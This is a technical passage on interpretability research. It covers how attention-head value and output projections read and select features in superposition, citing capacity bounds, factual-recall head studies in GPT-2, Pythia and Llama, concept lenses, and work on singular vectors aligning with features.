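The last step relies on the worst possible input. In most inputs, some of the interference is positive and some is negative, so it largely cancels and grows with √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a paper from September, works out this case. Fix a set of k active features with strengths of at most 1, and draw all m feature directions at random. Without other noise, every read-out is accurate to within ε with probability at least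 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The requirement now grows in proportion to k. The table shows how many active features each guarantee allows for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Both guarantees keep the error below 0.5, and the one in the second row has a 1 per cent chance of failure.

| Guarantee for linear read-outs | Growth of d | Active features allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | k² log m | 4 |
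| A fixed set of active features, with high probability | k log m | 26 |

Both numbers are conservative, because they come from conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. In Vompa's simulations, the true failure rate is below the formula's bound and, when failures are rare, close to a more precise estimate based on normal distributions.

A single head cannot give access to all million features. With 128 dimensions instead of 4,096, Vompa's formula gives no guarantee even for one active feature. A nonlinear decoder would not be enough either when 50 features are active, since the earlier estimate was that this would take about 500 dimensions.

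Reading a small number of chosen features is much easier. If the 128 rows of W_V are the representation vectors of 128 features with random directions, each row reads out one feature. Vompa's inequality, applied to these 128 read-outs in the full 4,096-dimensional space, shows that the chance of any being off by 0.5 or more is below 1 per cent, even with 50 active features. So a head is limited mainly by its number of independent read-outs, and superposition leaves each one accurate enough.

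These estimates assume random directions, so they are too optimistic for related attributes such as country and language, whose overlap does not average out. Vompa says the connection between these results and how language models work is speculative.

### Filtering before and after the value projection

W_V has no ReLU after it, so an error of 0.11 in the country read-out goes into the head's average and then into the residual stream. Any filtering has to happen in the attention weights or in later layers.

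Later layers can clean up a signal that is already good enough. If x is the country read-out of an on/off feature, two MLP neurons can compute

2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75)

This is 0 when x is below 0.25 and 1 when x is above 0.75, so it removes any error of up to 0.25. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds layers that remove such errors and shows that they let a deep network keep computing with features in superposition without errors accumulating. The results concern on/off features in very wide networks without attention.

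Adding an offset and a ReLU to a linear read-out cannot separate a feature's on and off states unless the linear score already separates them. Garg and colleagues prove that adding them to each read-out barely changes the number of on/off features that a layer can make accessible in every input.

The margin between on and off also matters. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear classifier may perfectly separate on from off for each of two features, yet by such a small margin that an MLP layer cannot make "both are on" linearly separable. A probe's accuracy can therefore overstate how well the rest of the model can use an attribute. Reporting the size of the read-out errors would avoid this.

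Elhage and colleagues found hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads delete information from the residual stream by reading it and writing back its negative. This would free space for later layers, and it could also filter out unwanted features that an earlier head had copied.

Attention selects tokens before averaging their values, and the softmax makes this selection nonlinear. With the weights of 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04 from the earlier example, the country signal is 0.76. If each of the four tokens has 50 unwanted features, unrelated to those of the other tokens, the typical interference along the country read-out is about 0.086. The signal is still about nine times the interference, as it was for "Paris" alone.

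If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and only "Paris" has a country, the country signal falls to 0.01 while the interference falls only to about 0.011, so the head can no longer read the country reliably. But a feature that all 100 tokens share at strength 1, such as a topic, would keep its signal at 1, with interference still at about 0.011. A head that attends broadly can therefore read a shared topic more accurately than a head that attends to one token.

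Averaging also removes the information about which token each attribute came from. If a head attends equally to "Paris" and "Tokyo", its output contains France, Japan, an initial P and an initial T, all at half strength, with no indication of which letter goes with which country.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) argues that the value side can amplify what attention has selected but cannot reliably repair a systematic error in where a head attends. Its analysis of queries and keys also finds that splitting a fixed total number of key dimensions among more, smaller heads reduces interference. The benefit remained when Adler added value projections to the experiments, but it comes from more accurate attention, so it doesn't imply that narrower value projections separate attributes better.

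### What all the heads keep together

The heads in a layer may together preserve the whole hidden state, even though each one drops most of it. Stacking the value projections of the 32 heads in a Pythia 6.9B layer gives a matrix with 32 × 128 = 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If this matrix is invertible, the 32 value vectors together determine the normalised hidden state that the heads take as input. Every direction is then outside the kernel of at least one head, so a feature whose direction lies in the kernels of 31 heads must affect the value vector of the remaining one.

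*Slim attention* (Graef and Wasielewski, 2025) uses the same fact about keys to save memory. Because the stacked key matrix is usually square in models where every head has its own keys and values, the method stores only the keys and recomputes the values from them. The paper demonstrates this on every layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, and notes that a large square matrix is extremely unlikely to have a determinant of exactly zero. In some models, the heads of a layer together produce more numbers than the hidden state contains, as in Google's T5-11B, where they produce 16,384 from a hidden state of 1,024.

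*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study of privacy risks, inverted the projections of LLaMA-7B and recovered the input text almost perfectly from the stored keys and values of the first layer. At the middle and last layers, the same procedure produced noise. The projections are still invertible there, but the inversion returns a hidden state that mixes information from the context and no longer matches a single token's embedding.

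An attribute missing from one head's values therefore remains in the residual stream at the city's own position, and another head may be copying it at the same time.

### When heads share their values

In grouped-query attention, groups of query heads share keys and values. *PeekKV* (2026) lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it. The layer's stacked value matrix then has only as many outputs as the head dimension times the number of groups (*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, 2026). When that product is smaller than d, the matrix cannot be invertible, and some directions lie in the kernel of every head's value projection.

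Each of the 8 value heads in Llama 3.1 8B has dimension 128, according to *AQUA* (2025), a study of more efficient attention. A layer's value vectors therefore contain 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per token. The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,072 of them, or three quarters, reach no other token through that layer's values.

The share is even larger in the family's bigger models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 8 key-value heads for all three sizes. Dividing the hidden dimension by the number of query heads gives a head dimension of 128 in each case.

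| Model | Hidden dimension | Query heads | Value heads | Value numbers per layer | Dimensions that every head drops, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 1,024 | 3,072 (75%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 7,168 (87.5%) |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 15,360 (93.75%) |

These dimensions are out of reach only for the attention heads of one layer. Another layer has a different kernel, and an MLP can copy a feature from a direction inside the next layer's kernel to one outside it. Sharing values may therefore put more pressure on a model to arrange its features by layer, so that the features to be passed to other tokens at each layer lie in the 1,024 dimensions that layer's heads can read.

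A projection can discard most directions of the hidden state and still leave enough information to identify the token. Luo and colleagues could not directly invert the projections in Llama 3.1 8B, as expected from the algebra. But they could identify nearly every token at the first, middle and last layers by running candidate tokens through the model and comparing the results with the stored keys and values. This works because the vocabulary is finite and different tokens rarely give identical results, even after a projection to fewer dimensions. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear probe could therefore look up the country of "Paris" from the token's identity alone, which is a good reason to restrict tests of isolation to linear read-outs.

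The four query heads that share a W_V in Llama 3.1 8B have a single value projection, with one kernel and one read subspace, so if the values isolate the country for one head, they do so for all four. The heads can differ only in where they attend and in their output matrices, which may write the country strongly in one head and hardly at all in another. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that sharing also reduces the freedom to change basis, because any change to the shared W_V requires the same compensating change in all four output matrices. These matrices therefore always act on the same 128 value coordinates, so we can directly compare which of them each head uses.

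## Do trained heads pull out particular attributes?

A value projection can in principle extract the country of "Paris" accurately while weakening most other attributes, but training doesn't necessarily produce heads that do this. Researchers have looked for such heads mainly in factual recall, where a prompt names a subject and a relation ("Paris is in the country of") and the model has to supply the attribute.

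When a head contributes "France" to the answer, either its value and output weights (W_V and W_O) or its attention pattern could have selected that attribute. Prompts that name the subject first help distinguish the two. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state of "Paris" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the country or the language. Each head's value vector for "Paris" is therefore also the same, and the rest of the prompt can change only how strongly each head attends to it. A head that contributes "France" only when the prompt is about the country must be selecting through its attention, while one that always contributes "France" and never "French" must be selecting through W_V and W_O.

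### Extraction from an enriched vector

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

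By that point the subject's hidden state holds far more than the answer. Multiplying a hidden state by the matrix the model uses for its final prediction ranks the whole vocabulary. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top words include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject's last token also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Most of this extra information comes from early MLP layers. Removing their output lowered the share of related words by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention layers.

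Geva and colleagues then ranked the vocabulary by what each attention layer adds at the last position. For 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2 per cent without access to the subject and to 31.5 per cent without access to the other tokens. When an attention layer extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

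A jump from 1,000th to first could reflect strong selection or a change of direction. A model may store "owned by Apple" along one direction and predict the word "Apple" along another. An OV circuit that maps the first direction to the second would move "Apple" to the top of the list, even if the value vector also held a dozen attributes that don't predict any particular word. The ranking also applies to the sum of all the heads in a layer over all the tokens they attend to, so it can't separate the effect of the values from that of the attention pattern.

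The weights of individual heads give more direct evidence. Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the token embeddings on both sides produces a table of scores for every pair of input and output tokens. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens in some head's table. In GPT-2, 150 heads held these mappings, and the heads with the most mappings held hundreds each. The value and output matrices therefore perform at least part of the selection. The method is approximate because heads read enriched hidden states when the model runs, not token embeddings.

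### Heads that ignore the question

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined heads one at a time, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, using 106 prompts covering ten relations. They used direct logit attribution, multiplying each token's term in a head's output by the prediction matrix to see how much it added to every word's logit, or score before the softmax. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer's logit as the relation's tokens did, and as a relation head if the reverse was true.

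| Component | What it promotes after "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Average share of the correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many countries, such as Italy and Spain | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds, with Italy favoured | 27% |
| MLP layers | Many countries | 30% |

The shares are averages over all the prompts and omit several components that lower the correct answer's score.

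Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks for. One of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues examined what such heads extract by multiplying the subject's hidden state directly by a head's OV circuit and the prediction matrix, without using the attention pattern. Head 9 in layer 21 returned "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but no confident answer for Stephen Hawking. Head 2 in layer 17 returned "USA" for Jordan, "Switzerland" for Federer and "India" for the Taj Mahal. The heads' weights therefore determine whether they extract a sport or a country.

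But that selection is broad. The country head also promotes "London" for Beckham and "Rome" for the Colosseum. The sport head returns "fight" for the Colosseum and "energies" for the physicist Niels Bohr. Heads often handle correlated attributes together, such as France and Paris, or basketball and the NBA. We would expect this if related attributes have heavily overlapping directions.

Attention contributed much less to the selection. On prompts about Michael Jordan, some subject heads attended strongly to his name regardless of the question, while others attended to it to varying degrees without a clear pattern. The country head attended more to the subject on prompts whose answer was a country or a city, but the researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries.

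The model can still answer correctly even if no head isolates the country of the Colosseum, because the heads' contributions add up. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". If these are the only three words, each group alone gives "Italy" a probability of 0.47, tied with one other word. Together they give "Italy" a score of 4, against 2 for each of the other words, and a probability of 0.79.

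Removing the direct contribution of each group of heads gives some evidence of what the model uses. For country prompts, the model's loss rose by 250 per cent without the subject heads and by 710 per cent without the relation heads. For sports prompts, the increases were 17 and 254 per cent respectively. A head can therefore extract an attribute very clearly without affecting the answer much.

Subject and relation heads are less clearly divided in the larger Pythia 6.9B, where one head attended only to the relation tokens but still promoted "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the correct sport. Earlier heads had evidently copied the player's attributes onto the word "sport". The value vector of a later token can therefore depend on both the subject and the question, so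 the argument from word order applies only to what a head reads at the subject.

Direct logit attribution is also limited because it detects only what points towards an output word. A head could pass on the spelling of a name for a later layer to use without affecting these scores. We therefore can't tell from the experiments which attributes are missing from the heads' values, only which ones the heads promote.

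### Newer models and a possible design

Llama 3 and Qwen3 models also seem to take much of the information about the relation from tokens other than the subject. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on five examples of each of five relations, such as parent and child. The probes identify the relation in a sentence, rather than an attribute of the subject, from what each head adds to the residual stream just before the model names the second entity. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but only 65 per cent when limited to what the heads took from the last token of the first entity. Guessing would give 20 per cent. Even the 65 per cent may include information from elsewhere in the text, because the prompt showed the whole sentence with blanks before the model filled them in.

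Heads can, at least in principle, select attributes cleanly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with one attention head per relation, and no MLP, can recall every fact about N subjects. In the paper's main construction, each subject's embedding is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and the model selects the block for the queried relation. The version without an MLP needs a head dimension of 6 log N. For a million subjects that is about 83 or 120, depending on whether the logarithm is natural or base 2, and either would fit into the 128 dimensions of a head in Pythia 6.9B.

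When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a network with an MLP, though, the MLP learned to select the attribute. It continued to work on an entirely new set of facts without retraining, once the subjects had suitable new embeddings. So a later layer may select the attribute even when a transformer's heads could do it.

### Two kinds of copying heads

Heads that copy text offer another test, since some copy meaning and others copy exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds by intervention. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The prompts repeated a sequence containing random tokens and a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers then replaced the first half of each prompt with other tokens, so that the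 model had nothing to copy, and restored the original output of one head at a time.

The researchers scored a head as a concept induction head if restoring it at the position just before the word made the word's second token more likely. This suggests that the head carries the whole word and not just its next token. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. The two rankings of heads overlapped little.

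In Llama 2 7B, replacing the outputs of the top concept heads with their averages damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left nonsense copying intact. Doing the same to token heads destroyed nonsense copying but not translation. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Results for token heads in Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

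Another experiment resembles the attribute swaps in RAVEL. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese instead. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. The result is good evidence that these heads' outputs carry meaning largely separate from language.

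But concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, where its meaning has accumulated, while token heads tend to attend to the next token to copy. The separation could therefore come partly from where the heads attend.

### Vector arithmetic with 80 heads

The most direct test removes attention and applies the heads' weights to the same hidden states. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B:

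L = Σ W_O W_V (summed over the 80 heads)

They call this matrix a concept lens, and built a token lens in the same way from the top 80 token heads. To test a lens, they used the analogies of word2vec:

1. Run the model on each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and save the hidden state of the word's last token at one layer.
2. Multiply each hidden state by L.
3. Compute L h_Athens − L h_Greece + L h_China.
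4. Check whether the nearest of the transformed vectors, among all the words in the task, is the one for Beijing.

The paper's main result is 80 per cent accuracy with the concept lens, compared with 47 per cent with raw hidden states, but it doesn't name a task or layer for these figures. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five worked examples. The token lens was better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both lenses handled plural nouns, but only the token lens handled plural verbs, where the ending reflects grammatical agreement more than meaning.

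Any sum of OV matrices might improve on raw hidden states, so Feucht and colleagues also tested the sum over all the model's heads. The concept or token lens beat this sum on most of the 14 word2vec tasks. The exceptions were turning adjectives into adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. A comparison with random sets of 80 heads would show how much the results depend on choosing these particular heads.

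Some failures follow from the arithmetic. For opposites, the method needs possible − impossible = impossible − possible, which holds only if the two vectors are identical. For mapping words to their first letters, it needs R − remember = R − river, so the lens would have to erase everything that distinguishes "remember" from "river". Relations such as which state a national park is in may be too complex for the hidden state of an isolated name to encode. The low accuracy for present participles is harder to explain, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the original sum.

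### What the lens keeps

A single head in Llama 2 7B has a head dimension of 128, so its OV matrix has rank at most 128. The 80 heads together have 10,240 value dimensions, which is enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Both lenses have full rank, so neither sends any direction to zero. A linear read-out of the original hidden state can find anything that a linear read-out can find after the lens.

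The lens must therefore help by changing the relative sizes of the attributes. Suppose each word has one number for meaning and one for spelling. The arithmetic gives (5, 1), while Beijing is at (5, 4) and Berlin is at (3, 1). Berlin is nearer, at a distance of 2, while Beijing is at a distance of 3. If a lens divides the second number by 10, Beijing's distance falls to 0.3 and Berlin's stays at 2. Beijing, the right word, is now nearer, although the lens has only weakened spelling and not removed it.

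Feucht and colleagues also tested lenses that do remove directions. They kept a lens matrix's largest singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space along its main directions, and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 singular values, twice the dimension of a single head. The concept heads' contribution to these analogies therefore fits into a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. That subspace can still carry other attributes, because projecting onto it keeps an average of one-sixteenth of a random direction's squared length.

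This is evidence that groups of trained heads are selective, but it says less about any one value projection:

- The sum combines heads from different layers and applies them all to a hidden state from one layer. No head in the running model computes this sum.
- The lens includes W_O, so the test can't credit the selection to the value projection alone.
- The nearest-neighbour search covers only the words in each task. The word2vec currency task has 30 countries, for example, so a correct answer has to beat only a few dozen alternatives.
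- The analogies involve no intervention on the model. The dual-route experiments show that the model uses the concept heads, but not that it depends on their weakening of spelling.

The search keeps the words from the original sum as possible answers, which makes it harder. A stricter test of selectivity would train separate probes for meaning and spelling on the values of individual heads.

### Selection in small transformers

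Networks trained on a single task make it easier to see what a head leaves out. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to count letters. Given a string of letters, a separator, a target letter and a colon, it had to output how often the target occurred in the string. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time. After the first layer, the hidden state of the target letter encodes the letter and its count. In the second layer, the colon attends almost entirely to that token.

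To see what information the colon receives, the researchers trained a second network to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same vector, within 10 per cent of its length. These inputs all had the same count but different target letters, which shows that the vector kept the count and largely lost the letter's identity. Since the head attends to a single token, its attention pattern can't have removed the letter, so the selection must happen in W_V and W_O. A faint trace of the letter could remain, because this test would miss a difference smaller than the 10 per cent threshold.

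*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer whose kept subspace is visible in its weights. The model was trained to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the numbers from 0 to 164 fall into eight classes according to which of these primes divide them. The model's embeddings place each class in a small subspace and represent its numbers there with a few wave-like patterns of different frequencies.

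One head's OV matrix could use 32 dimensions of the 128-dimensional hidden state, but 4 singular values account for 95 per cent of its variance and 8 for more than 99.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues compared the directions of this matrix with each class's subspace. The two agreed closely for about as many directions as the class has important frequencies (8 for the class with none of the three factors, 7 for the multiples of 3 alone), then diverged sharply. They interpret the matrix as a projection that sends the inputs into the subspace needed for the product.

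An OV matrix is the same for every input, so it can't choose a different subspace for each product. The matrix aligns with the subspaces of nearly all the classes, so Chen and colleagues infer that these subspaces overlap. A simpler reading is that the matrix keeps a few directions that the classes share and discards most of the rest. Any choice between classes would then have to come from the attention pattern, which varies by class in this head, or from the MLP. Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is "only correlational", and they have not tested whether the network fails when the projection changes.

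### Tracing a feature through a head

In a large model without known features, a sparse autoencoder can supply candidate directions to follow through a head's weights. In March 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a preliminary example in an 18-layer language model, using the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and an autoencoder trained on the residual stream at layer 9. They traced the answer in three steps:

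1. For each latent active on "Jordan", multiply its activation by its decoder direction d, and take the dot product with the gradient of the gap between the scores of "basketball" and "golf". This estimates how much the latent favours "basketball".
2. Multiply the direction of the top latent by the OV circuit of each head, and then by the normalisation and the prediction matrix.
3. Rank the heads by how much the result favours "basketball" over "golf".

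The top latent in step 1 was active on text about basketball, including words such as "layup" and "point guard". Many heads mapped its direction to words such as "basket" and "NBA", and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads mapped a baseball latent to baseball words and a tennis latent to tennis words. They seem to read a sport subspace that contains several features, much like the sport head in Pythia 2.8B.

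Steps 2 and 3 do not use the attention pattern. They show what a head would write if it attended to "Jordan", so a head could rank highly without ever attending there. They also test only the features someone chooses to trace. A head that strongly copies the basketball feature may also copy thousands of unrelated features.

### Connections that come from overlap alone

Tracing every feature through every head would produce many connections that the model has no use for. The strength of the connection from a feature with direction d_i to a later feature with probe vector b_j is

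c_ij = b_j · W_O W_V d_i

Suppose a head reads only the basketball direction and writes only the direction for the word "basketball", with a connection strength of 1. The head also connects every other feature to that word, with a strength equal to the feature's overlap with the basketball direction. Among a million features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 1,400 would have an overlap above 0.05 in size, and the largest would be around 0.08. Related features can overlap far more. If tennis overlapped with basketball by 0.6, the head would seem to turn tennis into "basketball" with a strength of 0.6.

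In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the toy model of superposition, where the entries of WᵀW are the connections between features. Without interference, each feature would connect only to itself, so they call the connections between different features interference weights. They trained two such networks from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature's connection to itself was strong in both networks, while the interference weights varied independently from one network to the other.

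A small threshold would filter out interference in that case. The researchers then built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and real connections between different features. Some real connections were now weaker than some of the interference, so no threshold on size could separate the two. Other measures that take little compute include a connection's average effect and how often it has any effect. A more principled test removes one connection at a time and checks whether the loss rises, but a large model has too many pairs of features to test them all.

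Olah and colleagues describe their note on interference weights as very preliminary, and its toy models contain no attention heads. Applying it to OV circuits is therefore an extrapolation, though the cause of interference is the same, since an OV circuit is also a linear map between sets of overlapping features. Interference weights do affect a head's output when their features are active, so they are misleading mainly as evidence of what the head has learned to do.

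The principled test is practical for a single connection, such as the one from the basketball latent through one head. It subtracts the latent's contribution from that head's output wherever the latent is active, then measures the change in loss on ordinary text. If the loss rises, the model benefits from the connection. If it doesn't, the connection may be interference, or other components may have compensated. Rushing and Nanda, whose research Anthropic summarised in the same update, found this kind of compensation, called self-repair, after removing whole heads. About 30 per cent of it came from normalisation. When several heads promote the same word, removing one shortens the hidden state, and normalisation then scales up the others' contributions.

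## What do a head's weights show about the subspaces it reads?

Tracing the basketball feature through a head required a starting direction, which came from a sparse autoencoder. The head's own weights can also supply candidate directions. They stay the same for every input and determine what the head can read, so one can study them without labelled data or a learned dictionary. But a head that reads a 128-dimensional subspace can read any direction in it, so the weights are informative about features only if some of those directions stand out.

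### Singular vectors as candidate features

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple terms, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

If M is a head's OV circuit, term k reads the hidden state along v_k, multiplies the result by the singular value σ_k, and writes it along u_k. The read directions v_1 to v_r, called right singular vectors, have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The same is true of the write directions u_1 to u_r, the left singular vectors. For a head in Pythia 6.9B, at most 128 terms are nonzero.

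In the simplest case, the decomposition recovers the feature directions exactly. Suppose a head reads country along (1, 0) with a gain of 3 and spelling along (0, 1) with a gain of 1, and writes the two in perpendicular directions. Its right singular vectors are then the country and spelling directions.

Singular vectors no longer match the features when the features overlap. Suppose the head instead reads country along (1, 0) and language along (0.6, 0.8), both with a gain of 1, and again writes them in perpendicular directions. The first right singular vector is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two feature directions, with a singular value of 1.26. The second is about (0.45, −0.89), along the difference between them, with a singular value of 0.63. Neither matches country or language, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and these two feature directions aren't.

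The read directions also depend on which matrix one decomposes. The change of basis in the value space described earlier does not affect the head's output. It changes the singular vectors of W_V, but they still span the same read subspace. The singular vectors of the products W_O W_V and W_Qᵀ W_K do not change, so researchers usually decompose the products. The read directions of an OV circuit therefore depend partly on how strongly W_O writes each part of the value vector.

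### A toy model with an attention head

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates when singular vectors match features. It concerns the QK matrix, Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where a head attends, and not the value projection.

The researchers add an attention head to the toy model of superposition. The toy model's hidden vectors serve as tokens, and the head scores a query token r against a key token s as rᵀΩs. They choose which features should attract attention by filling in a table T, where T_ij is how much the target score rises when feature i is in the query and feature j is in the key. Training adjusts the features and the head together to reduce both the error in reconstructing the features and the mismatch between the head's attention and the target attention.

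The first run had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed 10 opposite pairs. The researchers then rewarded the head for attending when feature 0 was in the query and feature 1 was in the key. After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose left singular vector matched feature 0 and whose right singular vector matched feature 1. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which left the remaining 18 to share eight dimensions.

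A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 rewarded pairs, with target scores that decreased steadily from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores. If each of those 40 features is perpendicular to every other feature, the remaining 60 have to fit into ten dimensions. Superposition therefore remained, but mostly among features the head did not use.

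Alignment developed one pair at a time. In a run with four rewarded pairs, the singular vector for the most important pair settled around step 1,500. The next moved into place by about step 4,000, and its feature then shifted abruptly towards being perpendicular to the first. Franco and colleagues suggest that singular vectors move because this reduces the attention error, while features move apart because this reduces interference.

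The result held for five random seeds, for 10 to 30 features in ten dimensions, and for head dimensions from 4 to 10. It failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4 per cent of tokens, because the rewarded pairs occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. In the default setting, each feature appeared in 52 per cent of tokens. Most features of language are much rarer than 4 per cent, although language models also train on far more data.

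### The singular vectors match probe vectors

A theorem explains the case of one rewarded pair. Let x_1 be the direction of the rewarded query feature and y_1 that of the rewarded key feature. Let X and Y be matrices whose columns are all the feature directions that can occur in queries and keys. After training, Ω has rank 1, and its singular vectors are

u_1 ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ x_1 and v_1 ∝ (YYᵀ)⁻¹ y_1

Multiplying by (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is a form of whitening, which compensates for directions that many features share. The proof has three steps:

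1. The attention error is lowest only when the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every input.
2. Two sets of scores give the same softmax weights only if they differ by a constant, so the gaps between the scores of different keys must also be equal.
3. Tokens vary in every direction of the space, so the gaps can agree on all inputs only if Ω equals the target matrix.

The whitened form comes from the proof's definition of the target matrix. The theorem therefore shows that training recovers this target, but it does not rule out other possible targets. The definition is still a natural choice, because the target matrix is the least-squares approximation to a score of 1 for the rewarded pair and 0 for every other pair.

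The running example shows what whitening does. With country along (1, 0) and language along (0.6, 0.8), XXᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the country direction by the inverse of XXᵀ gives (1, −0.75), the earlier probe vector for country. So a head's singular vectors should match probe vectors, not representation vectors. For country, the cosine similarity between the probe vector and the representation vector is 0.8.

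Multiplying a singular vector by XXᵀ undoes the whitening and returns the direction in which the model writes the feature. This improved the match in the toy model. If the features are independent and equally common, the covariance of the hidden states is proportional to XXᵀ and can be used in its place, so this step does not require knowing the features.

If the features are spread evenly over the space, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, whitening changes nothing, and the match with the feature directions is exact. Franco and colleagues also prove that the match is approximate when the features depart slightly from evenness. Their bound is informative only if the departure is below about 0.11 on their scale. They estimate a departure of 10 to 55 for GPT-2, depending on the layer, using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in place of the unknown features.

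To test cases the proof doesn't cover, the researchers froze a set of features in the toy model, stretched them unevenly by similar amounts, and trained only the head. Even with stretching near GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine similarity between a rewarded feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random direction in ten dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.61 to the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. The researchers also started with ideally arranged features and stretched them along only one direction.

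### More features than the head has dimensions

A head of dimension 5 has only five pairs of singular vectors. When Franco and colleagues gave such a head between five and ten rewarded feature pairs, the feature pairs with the highest target scores each still had their own pair of singular vectors, and the rest shared the pair with the smallest singular value. The same happened in a head of dimension 10 with up to 20 rewarded feature pairs.

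A head cannot distinguish features that share a pair of singular vectors. Suppose a head should link questions about countries to country names and questions about spelling to initial letters. If both links use the same singular vectors, the head will also attend to initial letters when the question is about countries. In a head with too many features to read, then, the strongest singular vectors may be good candidates for features, while the weakest are mixtures.

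### The test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Without a list of a language model's true features, Franco and colleagues could test only a consequence of alignment. A head's score splits into one contribution for each pair of singular vectors:

rᵀΩs = (r · u_1) σ_1 (v_1 · s) + (r · u_2) σ_2 (v_2 · s) + …

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few of these terms should account for most of the score. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the researchers decomposed the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

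They used sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift, like the earlier one about Mary and John. In Pythia 160M, they used one prompt to examine a dozen heads that earlier research had linked to this task. Late in training, one to four of the 64 terms were usually enough to reach the full score difference. That number had fallen during training, much as it did in the toy model. In GPT-2, averaged over 128 prompts, a few terms were also enough for most of the heads.

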